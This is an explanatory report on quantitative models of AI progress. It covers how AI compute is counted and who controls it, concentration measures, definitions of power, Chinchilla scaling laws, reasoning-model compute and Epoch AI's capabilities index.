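# Quantitative models of AI progress and the link between computing resources and societal power

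## What the models measure, and what they mean by compute and power

Quantitative models of AI progress are formulas, fitted curves and simulations that researchers use to estimate what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Most of them start from compute, the computing power used to build and run AI systems. Some cover only the technology, estimating how large the next systems will be, what they will cost, or when one might do a particular job. Researchers use others to infer a company's or country's economic, military or political power from its compute. That inference takes many steps, and the early ones are supported by much better evidence than the later ones.

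### Compute

Today's AI systems are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values. Specialised chips do the arithmetic needed to set these values and then to use them. One addition or multiplication, in the number format that most of this arithmetic uses, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Researchers measure the amount of computation in FLOP and its speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. A cluster of chips running at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s performs 10²⁵ FLOP in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), the training run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first to pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

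During training, the network works through a vast body of data while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its values. The compute used for this affects how good the model is. Inference is every use of the finished model, and the compute available for it affects how many copies can work at once. A single training run takes far more compute than a single answer. One running copy may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular model needs many copies to answer millions of people.

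FLOP/s is a workable but slightly crude measure, because a chip's memory and its connections to other chips also affect how much useful work it does. *AI scaling*, a running collection of data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs, reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6 times.

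### Why modellers count compute

Lists of the inputs to AI systems usually include data, algorithms, compute and the people who combine them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains how compute differs from the others. Chips are physical objects with published specifications, so an outsider can count them and add up their speed. They have a price, so a buyer can calculate how much compute a given sum will buy. A chip also has finite throughput, so nobody else can use the capacity that one company is using.

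Nothing else on the list behaves this way. People around the world can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government failed to restrict even one encryption method when it tried in the 1970s. Talent is scarce but hard to measure, because citation counts vary by field and favour older researchers. These differences matter a great deal for models of rivalry, because a modeller can only calculate shares of something that rivals have to divide between them, and rivals can all use the same published algorithm.

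But how easy an input is to count is a poor guide to how important it is. Sastry and colleagues point out that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, came from people working with about as much compute and data as their predecessors had. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to put a number on compute's contribution. They used a standard formula from economics:

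Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is research output, K the stock of computing capacity, L the number of people in relevant occupations, and A a general productivity term. The exponent α is the weight of compute, so at α = 0.20, 1% more compute yields about 0.2% more output. This value of α comes from US industry statistics, in which research organisations pay their employees roughly 80% of the value they add, and was not fitted to the AI data. The model fits the data on papers and patents well. Compute that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in ten, and 32 to the power 0.20 is 2, which matches the ten-year doubling in the record.

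Douglas and Verstyuk's model does less well on AI benchmarks, standard tests of what models can do, where scores have doubled every two and a half to three years. One explanation they offer is that AI's share of all computing has grown, while their model holds it fixed. A simpler reason for caution is that compute is a large part of a leading AI developer's costs, far larger than in research organisations generally, so the same method applied to those developers would give a higher α.

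### The chain from chips to power

The full argument runs like this:

money → chips → training compute → capability → lead over rivals → AI labour and output → power

AI labour means the work that running AI systems do, expressed as a number of human workers. It is where inference compute comes in.

Sales and spending figures cover the start of the chain. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Training compute is harder to determine. Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,700 models, but the leading developers have become secretive, so outsiders have to estimate. OpenAI described the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4.

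Pilz and colleagues write the steps from money to a trained model as two functions. An investment of i dollars buys b operations, so b = f_h(i), where f_h is the price performance of hardware. Those operations produce a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a is the efficiency of the algorithms. Together:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so the same money buys a better model every year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

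Performance in this formula is a narrow technical score, such as a model's error in predicting the next word. Fitted formulas called scaling laws relate it closely to compute. Capability, meaning the problems a model can solve, is much harder to predict from performance. The data on this step is plentiful but noisy.

The claim that a lead in AI can last relies heavily on theory. In Pilz and colleagues' model, the biggest investor stays ahead because each efficiency gain that lets a smaller rival catch up with last year's best model also helps the leader. This result assumes that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, that nobody hits a ceiling on useful performance, and that no rival gets hold of the leader's model. They go on to relax all three assumptions. The part of the argument about AI labour and output relies even more on theory, in this case growth theory, because no economy has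 yet run on AI labour at scale.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a model of competition between two states, assumes that a country's power in AI depends on its total computing capacity, measured in zettaFLOPS (units of 10²¹ FLOP/s). Clancy and Naugle accept that whether AI becomes an instrument of national power at all is open to legitimate debate.

*The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) follows the early use of computers in weather forecasting. After the Second World War, the United States had a young computer industry, public institutions willing to use it and a near-monopoly on scientific talent. Together, these made it the world leader in computer forecasting, a lead it has since lost. This history is only a partial test of the link between compute and power, because leading in weather forecasting is not the same as having power over other countries.

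### Four kinds of model

**Trend extrapolation** takes a measured growth rate and continues it. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3 times a year, since xAI's Colossus 1 opened in August 2024, and it extends single-site trends to 2028. The method doesn't require a theory of why growth happens, so it can't predict when the rate will change. For example, the total capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, more slowly than during the surge of 2023.

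In a **requirement model**, the modeller estimates how much compute a capability needs, and then when somebody will be able to afford it. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an essay from around 2023, argues for forecasting this way, by mapping training compute to performance and performance to the tasks AI can automate. It gives a 47% chance of transformative AI (broadly, AI that would speed up economic growth many times over) before 2043. That figure is now old, but it is still difficult to make such a forecast because everything depends on the estimated requirement, and the essay concedes that for most tasks in the economy nobody had data on how AI was improving.

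**Growth models with feedback** add a loop in which output buys chips, the chips run AI workers, and the workers produce more output, part of which buys more chips. The same essay gives a simple version, starting from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and assuming that someone writes software as useful per operation as the brain. At 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, running this software continuously at the brain's rate for a year would cost about $79,000. If society then put 45% of its output into new computing hardware, the economy would grow by more than 30% a year, with no new inventions and no fall in the price of compute. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the assumption about software, and according to the essay, physical bottlenecks would probably stop the process at some point.

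**Strategic models** include a rival who reacts. Clancy and Naugle's model is so far a diagram of causes and effects, without equations. A state that wants more AI needs chips, electricity, water, data and skilled people, each of which takes a different length of time to supply. Chips are useless without electricity, for example, so growth stalls when any input runs short. The rival can respond by expanding its own inputs or by damaging the other state's through economic pressure, cyberattacks or drone attacks on data centres. None of the other kinds of model accounts for this. However, the diagram yields no numbers, so nobody can yet check it against data.

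### What "power" means

Political scientists have argued about this word for a long time, and one part of the dispute matters here. In 1957 Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, defined power as a relation between people: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He gave it a measure. Let p₁ be the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and p₂ the probability if A does not. The amount of A's power is

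M = p₁ − p₂

His example is a student with a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request leaves the chance at 1%, so M is zero. A threat to fail the student raises it to 99%, so M is 0.98.

Dahl distinguishes this from the base of power, the resources that A could draw on. The base is inert until somebody uses it. A stock of AI chips is such a base, and a government could use it by threatening to cut off another country's supply. M would then be the difference the threat makes to what the other country does. Dahl also denies that power can be measured on a single scale. An actor can have great power over one set of decisions and none over another, and he sees no non-arbitrary way to add them up.

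John Mearsheimer, in *Wealth and Power*, a chapter on measuring the strength of states, instead defines power as a state's material resources, above all its military forces and the wealth and population behind them. He objects that if power means getting one's way, nobody can assess it until the contest is over. Napoleon had 674,000 troops for his Russian campaign of 1812 against 409,000 Russian regulars, and lost. Defining power by outcomes would make Russia the more powerful state, which Mearsheimer thinks is absurd because the stronger side lost to strategy, weather and disease. Jeffrey Hart, in *Three approaches to the measurement of power in international relations* (1976), compared measuring power as control over resources, over other actors and over outcomes. He preferred outcomes, partly because only that approach accounts for states that depend on one another or act together.

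Forecasters need something they can measure beforehand, and that has to be resources, perhaps with a country's liabilities subtracted from its assets, as Beckley recommends in *The Power of Nations*. But if power is defined as resources, and compute is one of them, then "more compute means more power" is true by definition. For the link from compute to power to be a substantive claim, power has to mean the ability to bring about outcomes that others resist, with compute as one of the things that may help.

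### Totals and shares

Power over a rival is also relative, so modellers usually compare actors by their share of total compute. Capability is not relative, since in the formula p = f_a(b) a model's performance depends only on its developer's own compute and algorithms.

Suppose there are three actors and each doubles its compute.

| Actor | Compute before | Compute after | Share before | Share after |
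|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 120 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 30 | 60 | 30% | 30% |
| C | 10 | 20 | 10% | 10% |

All three can now train better models, but their shares of compute are the same, so a measure based only on shares shows no change. Suppose, though, that a dangerous capability, such as finding serious flaws in other people's software, takes 50 units of compute. Only A had it before the doubling, but now B has it too. This is a new problem for A that its unchanged 60% share doesn't reflect.

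When growth is uneven, the two measures can move in opposite directions. If A doubles, B grows by half and C stands still, B goes from 30 units to 45 while its share falls from 30% to about 26%. B is more capable than before but weaker relative to A. Which measure matters depends on the use. B is better off for designing medicines, but worse off in what Pilz and colleagues call zero-sum competition, such as high-speed trading or a lawsuit, where all the value comes from beating the opponent and a competitor with even a small advantage can take most of the winnings.

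In practice, shares of computing capacity can change slowly while the total grows quickly. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) compares countries using the Top500, a public list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The top 5% of countries held 58% of the listed capacity in 1993 and 65% in 2023, even though the machines became far faster over that period.

The meaning of a share also depends on its denominator. The sovereignty score that Clancy and Naugle propose divides the compute a country controls by all the compute it can draw on, including foreign supplies. A country with one small data centre of its own and no foreign suppliers would get a perfect score. Their measure of national power starts from a total rather than a share. If two rivals both doubled their totals, each would record a gain in power even though the balance between them had not changed.

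## Counting AI compute and who controls it

Calculating anyone's share of the world's AI compute requires a total, which nobody publishes. Chip companies report revenue but rarely say how many chips they sold, and most AI developers disclose little about the hardware they use. Researchers therefore estimate the total from sales figures, customs records, observations of data centres, and what companies reveal about their spending and electricity use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to roughly 20 million Nvidia H100s.

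### H100-equivalents

Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, which makes it a convenient unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts every other chip into it:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast as an H100, so 1.5 million of them count as one million H100-equivalents. Counting chips alone can mislead even over a few months. Epoch AI found that the number of Google chips shipped by Broadcom rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster.

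The speeds in the formula are for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. Chips can also work with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise but take about twice as long. The choice of format doesn't affect most comparisons, because nearly every chip slows down by the same factor. But if a chip has no 8-bit mode, the database uses its 16-bit speed, so a chip that equals the H100 at 16 bits would count as only half an H100. Huawei has published no 8-bit speed for its Ascend 910C, one of China's main AI chips, so the researchers assume it is twice the 16-bit speed.

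The formula also uses peak speeds from specification sheets, so it leaves out the effects of memory and connections between chips. The Inference Performance Index in Epoch AI's *AI chips* accounts for them.

### Estimating sales

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how the number of chips sold is estimated. For Nvidia and its competitor AMD, the researchers divide revenue by an average price. AMD reported more than $5 billion in AI chip revenue for 2024, and reports and analysts put the price of its main model, the MI300X, at $10,000 to $15,000. If the whole $5 billion had come from that model, AMD would have sold between about 333,000 and 500,000 of them. Google buys its chips through Broadcom, so the researchers start with Broadcom's AI revenue, subtract networking equipment, and divide Google's share by a price they estimate from production costs and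 a likely profit margin.

You and colleagues have much less evidence for Amazon. Satellite images and company statements suggest that two Amazon campuses held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026. They judge that this was about half of all Trainium2 chips, which gives an estimated total of 2.5 million. For Huawei, they rely on outside estimates of its 2025 output, which include 805,000 chips from the research firm SemiAnalysis, 700,000 from the broker Bernstein and 200,000 from the US Commerce Department. The lowest figure may cover only chips that China can make without foreign parts. You and colleagues settle on about 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100-equivalents.

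Most of the database's 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times that estimate. The database leaves out smaller chip makers and doesn't subtract retired chips. The delay between selling a chip and switching it on is a bigger problem because the industry is growing so fast. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and only about 12 million if it takes six. None of these figures accounts for chips that are switched on but idle.

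Sales data is better at showing growth, since an error that is the same every quarter cancels out. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's customers rushed to buy H100s. Since 2024, quarterly sales have doubled every nine months, Epoch AI reported in October 2026. There are signs that growth has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next generation of chips. The nine-month figure covers only the compute added each quarter. The total stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025.

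### Customs records

Sales figures seldom show which country a chip ends up in, so Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. In October 2026, it estimated that the United States had received 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 and China about 10%, including China's own chips.

Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data up to June 2026, adds that China received about 18% of the chips by number. If both figures are right, the average AI chip in China is a little over half as powerful as the world average. The newsletter puts the US share at 60% to 63% from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. An investment newsletter is a weak source for such details, although its totals match Epoch AI's.

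Customs officers record goods under codes that don't fit AI hardware well. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) found that US imports under the code for graphics processors were far lower than Nvidia's production of these chips in Taiwan would imply. They suggest that many of the chips cross the border inside servers or graphics cards, which have their own codes. Adding more codes to the count brings in unrelated goods such as laptops, and two countries may classify the same shipment differently.

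The mismatch extends well beyond AI. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) argues that the United States must import about 15% of the world's chips of all kinds to meet its needs. But the country reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, about 5% of world exports of around $800 billion. The world figure is somewhat too high because UN data treats Hong Kong and mainland China as separate, so it counts chips shipped between them as exports.

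Smugglers falsify records, but they sometimes leave a trace. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but differences in classification could also produce gaps, so this evidence is only suggestive on its own. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000.

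That range makes a large difference to China's share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. On a world total of 20 million, adding the smuggled chips raises this to a little over 8% at the median, with a range of about 6.5% to 13%. Even the top of the range is far below the US share.

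### Observing data centres

Researchers at Epoch AI also track large AI data centres through satellite images and permits, which show each site's location, electrical capacity and construction progress. The images don't show the chips inside, so if the operator hasn't named them, the researchers have to guess the chip model and infer the number of chips from the power supply.

Chip counts for planned sites can be rough. Epoch AI estimated that a site OpenAI and Microsoft were planning in Wisconsin would have 700,000 chips, based on a stated capacity of 1.5 gigawatts and assuming a particular Nvidia chip. The same entry quotes a source who estimated about a million chips for that capacity.

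The database with that entry covers clusters, groups of chips that work together. In May 2025 it put the United States at about three-quarters of world cluster performance and China at 15%. The US figure is close to the 72% from customs data, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because the cluster data is a snapshot of the systems researchers had found, while the customs estimate adds up more than four years of deliveries. According to *Epoch AI*, a news brief from Tech Jacks Solutions, the database contains only 10% to 20% of the world's cluster performance. The missing part isn't a random sample either. The Federal Reserve treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because so much of China's computing infrastructure is hidden. For a country's share of all AI chips, the customs estimate is the better starting point, despite its faults.

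Observation works best for the largest sites, which are hard to hide. Epoch AI used data on these sites to report in June 2026 that the record for compute at a single site was doubling every seven months. At the end of 2025 the record was about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or only about 3% of the compute then running worldwide. Meta's Prometheus site had raised it to about 760,000 by late May 2026, and Colossus 2 in Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX), was due to reach 1.1 million in July.

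In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, had 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. If Colossus 2 has reached its planned size, that is about 77,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the size of the world's largest site in August 2024. But this compares only two sites, and Horinger isn't the largest in China. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, or 12% of Colossus 2's planned capacity.

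### What each company uses

OpenAI is the only leading AI developer to have published the electrical capacity of its data centres over several years. That capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on this capacity and the likely mix of chips.

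Spending provides a rough check on estimates of a company's compute. OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025. At an illustrative price of $2 per H100 per hour, that would rent about 900,000 H100s for the whole year, which is consistent with a fleet that grew from just under 400,000 to 1.7 million over those twelve months. At $3 per hour, it would rent only about 600,000, so the result depends heavily on the assumed price.

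The table gives the estimates for five developers in December 2025. The last column assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% interval | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
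| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together have 22%. If only 12 million H100-equivalents were running, they would have 30%. Uncertainty about how many were running explains most of the 20% to 30% range that Epoch AI gives for the three. All five developers together probably used less than half the world's AI compute. Much of the rest went to smaller developers and to other kinds of AI, including the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

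The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because neither parent company discloses how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory and everything else. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic mainly omit the compute that cloud companies use when they sell access to these developers' models to their own customers. Including it would add about a quarter to each estimate.

These shares can change quickly. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's compute between them and kept quadrupling every year while the world total tripled, their share would grow by a third each year and pass 80% after five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, but it shows that the two companies can't outgrow the industry for long, because once they use most of the world's compute, they can only grow as fast as chip makers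 increase the supply.

### Who owns the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so its ranking is quite different from a ranking by use. Google ranks first, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total. According to longform.social, which relays the same data, Microsoft has just under 3.5 million, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Epoch AI estimates that Google and these four companies together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

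Renting can quickly change who uses a data centre without changing who owns it. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, one of its competitors. The chips still count as SpaceXAI's by ownership but now count as Anthropic's by use. Epoch AI's table of data centres now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 back to 2024, so past shares of compute by user calculated from it would be wrong.

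### Location, ownership and supply

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three forms of control over compute. A government has legal authority over the chips on its territory, a company decides what to do with the chips it owns, and the companies and countries that make chips can refuse to supply more.

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre at Sines, on the Portuguese coast, had about 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026. The compute belongs to Nscale, a British cloud company, the chips are from Nvidia, an American one, and the user is Microsoft. The site would count towards Portugal's compute by location, Britain's by ownership and America's by supply.

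Portugal could regulate the Sines site or cut off its electricity, and Nscale could decline to renew Microsoft's contract. The US government can't easily control chips already installed in Portugal, but it could stop Nvidia from sending more. That would matter a great deal at Sines, because 93% of the 470,000 H100-equivalents planned there by September 2027 had yet to arrive.

The way compute is counted can also affect comparisons between rivals. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud company, which is legal despite US limits on selling such chips to China. Counting chips by location or by owner would leave this compute out of the total for Chinese companies.

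Few countries have control in any of the three senses. According to Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*, a Croatian account of an analysis from the University of Oxford, only 33 countries host data centres that can train or run AI models, and 24 have the kind needed to train advanced ones. Only the United States and China have AI chips from domestic makers, and US companies make over 95% of the world's. The sales estimates put Huawei's combined output for 2024 and 2025 at about 710,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.5% of the 20 million in the world total, and the other makers in that total are all American.

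American companies design these chips but don't control every step of production. Epoch AI tracks three critical components. For two of them, advanced silicon wafers and the packaging that joins chips to memory, it counts only the output of the Taiwanese company TSMC. Huawei also relied on TSMC until the United States tightened its export controls, and it still needs foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get that memory.

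Cutting off a country's supply of AI chips takes time to have an effect, because the country keeps the chips it already has. But at recent growth rates, it may not take long. If the world's AI compute tripled in a year, a country that started with 10% of it and received no more chips would end the year with about 3%.

### Two measures of concentration

Analysts often want a single number for how concentrated compute is. The simplest is the leader's share, which for ownership is Google's 25%. It takes no account of how the other 75% is divided. The Herfindahl index does. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of all the holders, then

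H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is 1 when a single holder has everything and 1/n when n holders have equal shares, so 1/H is the number of equal-sized holders that would give the same H. Squaring the shares gives large holders more weight. If Microsoft bought all of Oracle's chips, the leader's share would stay at 25%, but H would rise by about 0.018.

For the five largest owners at the end of 2025, the calculation is

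0.25² + 0.175² + 0.125² + 0.1125² + 0.05² = 0.124

The remaining owners hold about 29%. None holds more than Oracle's 5%, so together they add at most 0.29 × 0.05, or about 0.014, to H. H is therefore between 0.12 and 0.14.

The same method works for countries. With shares of 72% for the United States and 10% for China, H is at least 0.53. It would reach its maximum of 0.56 if a single other country held the remaining 18%.

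| Grouped by | Leader | Leader's share | H | Equal-sized holders (1/H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that owns the chips, end of 2025 | Google | 25% | 0.12–0.14 | 7–8 |
| Country that received the chips, 2022 to mid-2026 | United States | 72% | 0.53–0.56 | 1.8–1.9 |
| Home country of the chip designer, end of 2025 | United States | 96% | 0.93 | 1.1 |

The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when H is above 0.18. Ownership of AI compute is only moderately concentrated by that standard, while location and supply are far above the threshold, even though all three rows describe much the same chips. The index treats every holder as independent. That is reasonable for judging whether a new AI company could rent compute from another owner if Google refused it, but it is a poor assumption for judging what the US government could do, because the five largest owners are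 all American companies subject to the same laws.

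## How compute turns into capability

Chip counts show how much compute a company could use, but not how good its models will be. Researchers can predict a language model's average error in guessing the next word from just its size and the amount of text it learns from. It is harder to predict from that error which problems the model can solve, or to separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

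### The scaling law

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its error, which researchers call the loss, is low when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that actually come next. The standard formula for it is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network.
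- D is the number of tokens the model trains on.
- E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^b the extra loss from having finite data.
- A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

Training compute C, in FLOP, is approximately

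C = 6ND

Making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

With a fixed budget C, a developer who wants a bigger model has to train it on fewer tokens, since D = C/(6N). The loss is lowest at the point where shifting a little compute from one to the other no longer helps. Setting the derivative to zero puts that point at

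a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Together with C = 6ND, this shows how the best N and D grow with the budget (∝ means "in proportion to"):

N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) and D ∝ C^(a/(a+b))

Putting these back into the formula makes both error terms shrink at the same rate:

L − E ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

The reducible part of the loss falls as a power of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues, who published the formula in 2022, found a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which makes the combined exponent 0.154. Ten times as much compute leaves 70% of the reducible loss, a hundred times leaves 49%, and a thousand times leaves about 35%. Each tenfold increase requires adding ten times as much compute as the one before, but removes less of the loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute.

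The exponent relating compute to reducible loss varies with the training text and how it is split into tokens. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 on small models. At that rate, ten times more compute removes only 19% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times more compute.

### Kaplan and Chinchilla

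Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), these trends held over a millionfold range. Kaplan's team advised developers to put most of any extra compute into bigger models and relatively little into more data.

This advice was wrong. As Gundlach and colleagues recount, later researchers traced the mistake to the small models in the experiments, a parameter count that left out some parameters, and a warm-up phase of the same length in every training run. Hoffmann and colleagues, who counted all the parameters, concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla, and the formula is often named after it.

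Gopher, an earlier model from the same company, DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. C = 6ND gives about 5 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, so they cost nearly the same. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7), the formula predicts these losses:

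| Model | Loss from finite size | Loss from finite data | Total, including E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Gopher was far too big for the amount of data it was trained on. Chinchilla did better on most tests, and it took less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that by 2023 this correction helped a leading developer as much as having about 3.7 times more compute, assuming that developers had previously followed Kaplan's advice. It made almost no difference at the scale of Kaplan's own experiments, where the two recipes are nearly the same.

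### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

The scaling law describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since late 2024, the leading models have also had extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. C = 6ND doesn't fully account for the compute this takes, because the model must generate its attempts before learning from them. The loss in the scaling law also doesn't measure the result of this training.

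Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Producing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 500-token answer, but 2 × 10¹⁵ if it writes 10,000 tokens, most of them reasoning. The same trained model can now be more or less capable depending on how much inference compute its user pays for. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored 50 with reasoning and 41 without it on an index that averages ten benchmarks.

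Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite this figure and add that the gain comes with substantially higher running costs. Training compute used to be a good guide to the cost of a given level of capability, but it is a worse one now that part of that cost comes from generating each answer.

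### Why lower error is not yet capability

If a model's loss falls by 0.05, the formula doesn't show which predictions improved. The model might be better at algebra, or only at guessing common phrases. Losses on different collections of text are also hard to compare, and some of the most useful changes don't appear in the loss. Teaching a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it far more useful without making pretraining any more efficient.

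Small improvements can also produce what looks like sudden success. If a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes the whole task without an error only 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9%, it succeeds 95% of the time. This arithmetic is too simple, because real models can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, but it shows why a smooth curve for loss doesn't imply a smooth curve for the share of tasks completed.

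Benchmarks measure solved problems directly, but each can distinguish models only within a narrow range of ability. OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. Two strong models can both get nearly everything right on an easy test, so their scores won't show which is stronger. Most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within a few years, which makes it difficult to compare capability with compute over longer periods.

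### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for general capability. Each model has a capability m. Each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope s, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A logistic curve, which is shaped like an S, links them:

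score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(m − d)))

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. With a slope of 3, a model one unit above scores 95%.

This makes it possible to compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model X scores 50% on an easy benchmark, model Z scores 70% on a hard one, and model Y scores 90% on the easy one and 30% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark's difficulty is 0, then X has a capability of 0 and Y has 2.2. Given Y's score on the hard benchmark, its difficulty must be about 3.0, so Z's capability must be about 3.9.

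Real scores never fit this neatly, so Ho and colleagues looked for the values that fit best overall. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with three scores or fewer. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty wouldn't change any prediction, and neither would stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. They therefore fixed WinoGrande, a test of common sense, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

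The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the index doesn't assume the link between compute and capability that it is used to measure.

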